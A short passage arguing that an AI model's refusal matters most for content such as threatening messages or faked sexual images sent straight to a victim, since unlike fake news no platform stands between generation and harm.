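Once fake news has been generated, the remaining place to stop it is usually the platform that spreads it, which may act only after many people have seen it. A threatening message or faked sexual image sent directly to the victim does harm as soon as it arrives, so an AI model's refusal to produce it may be the only chance to prevent that harm.
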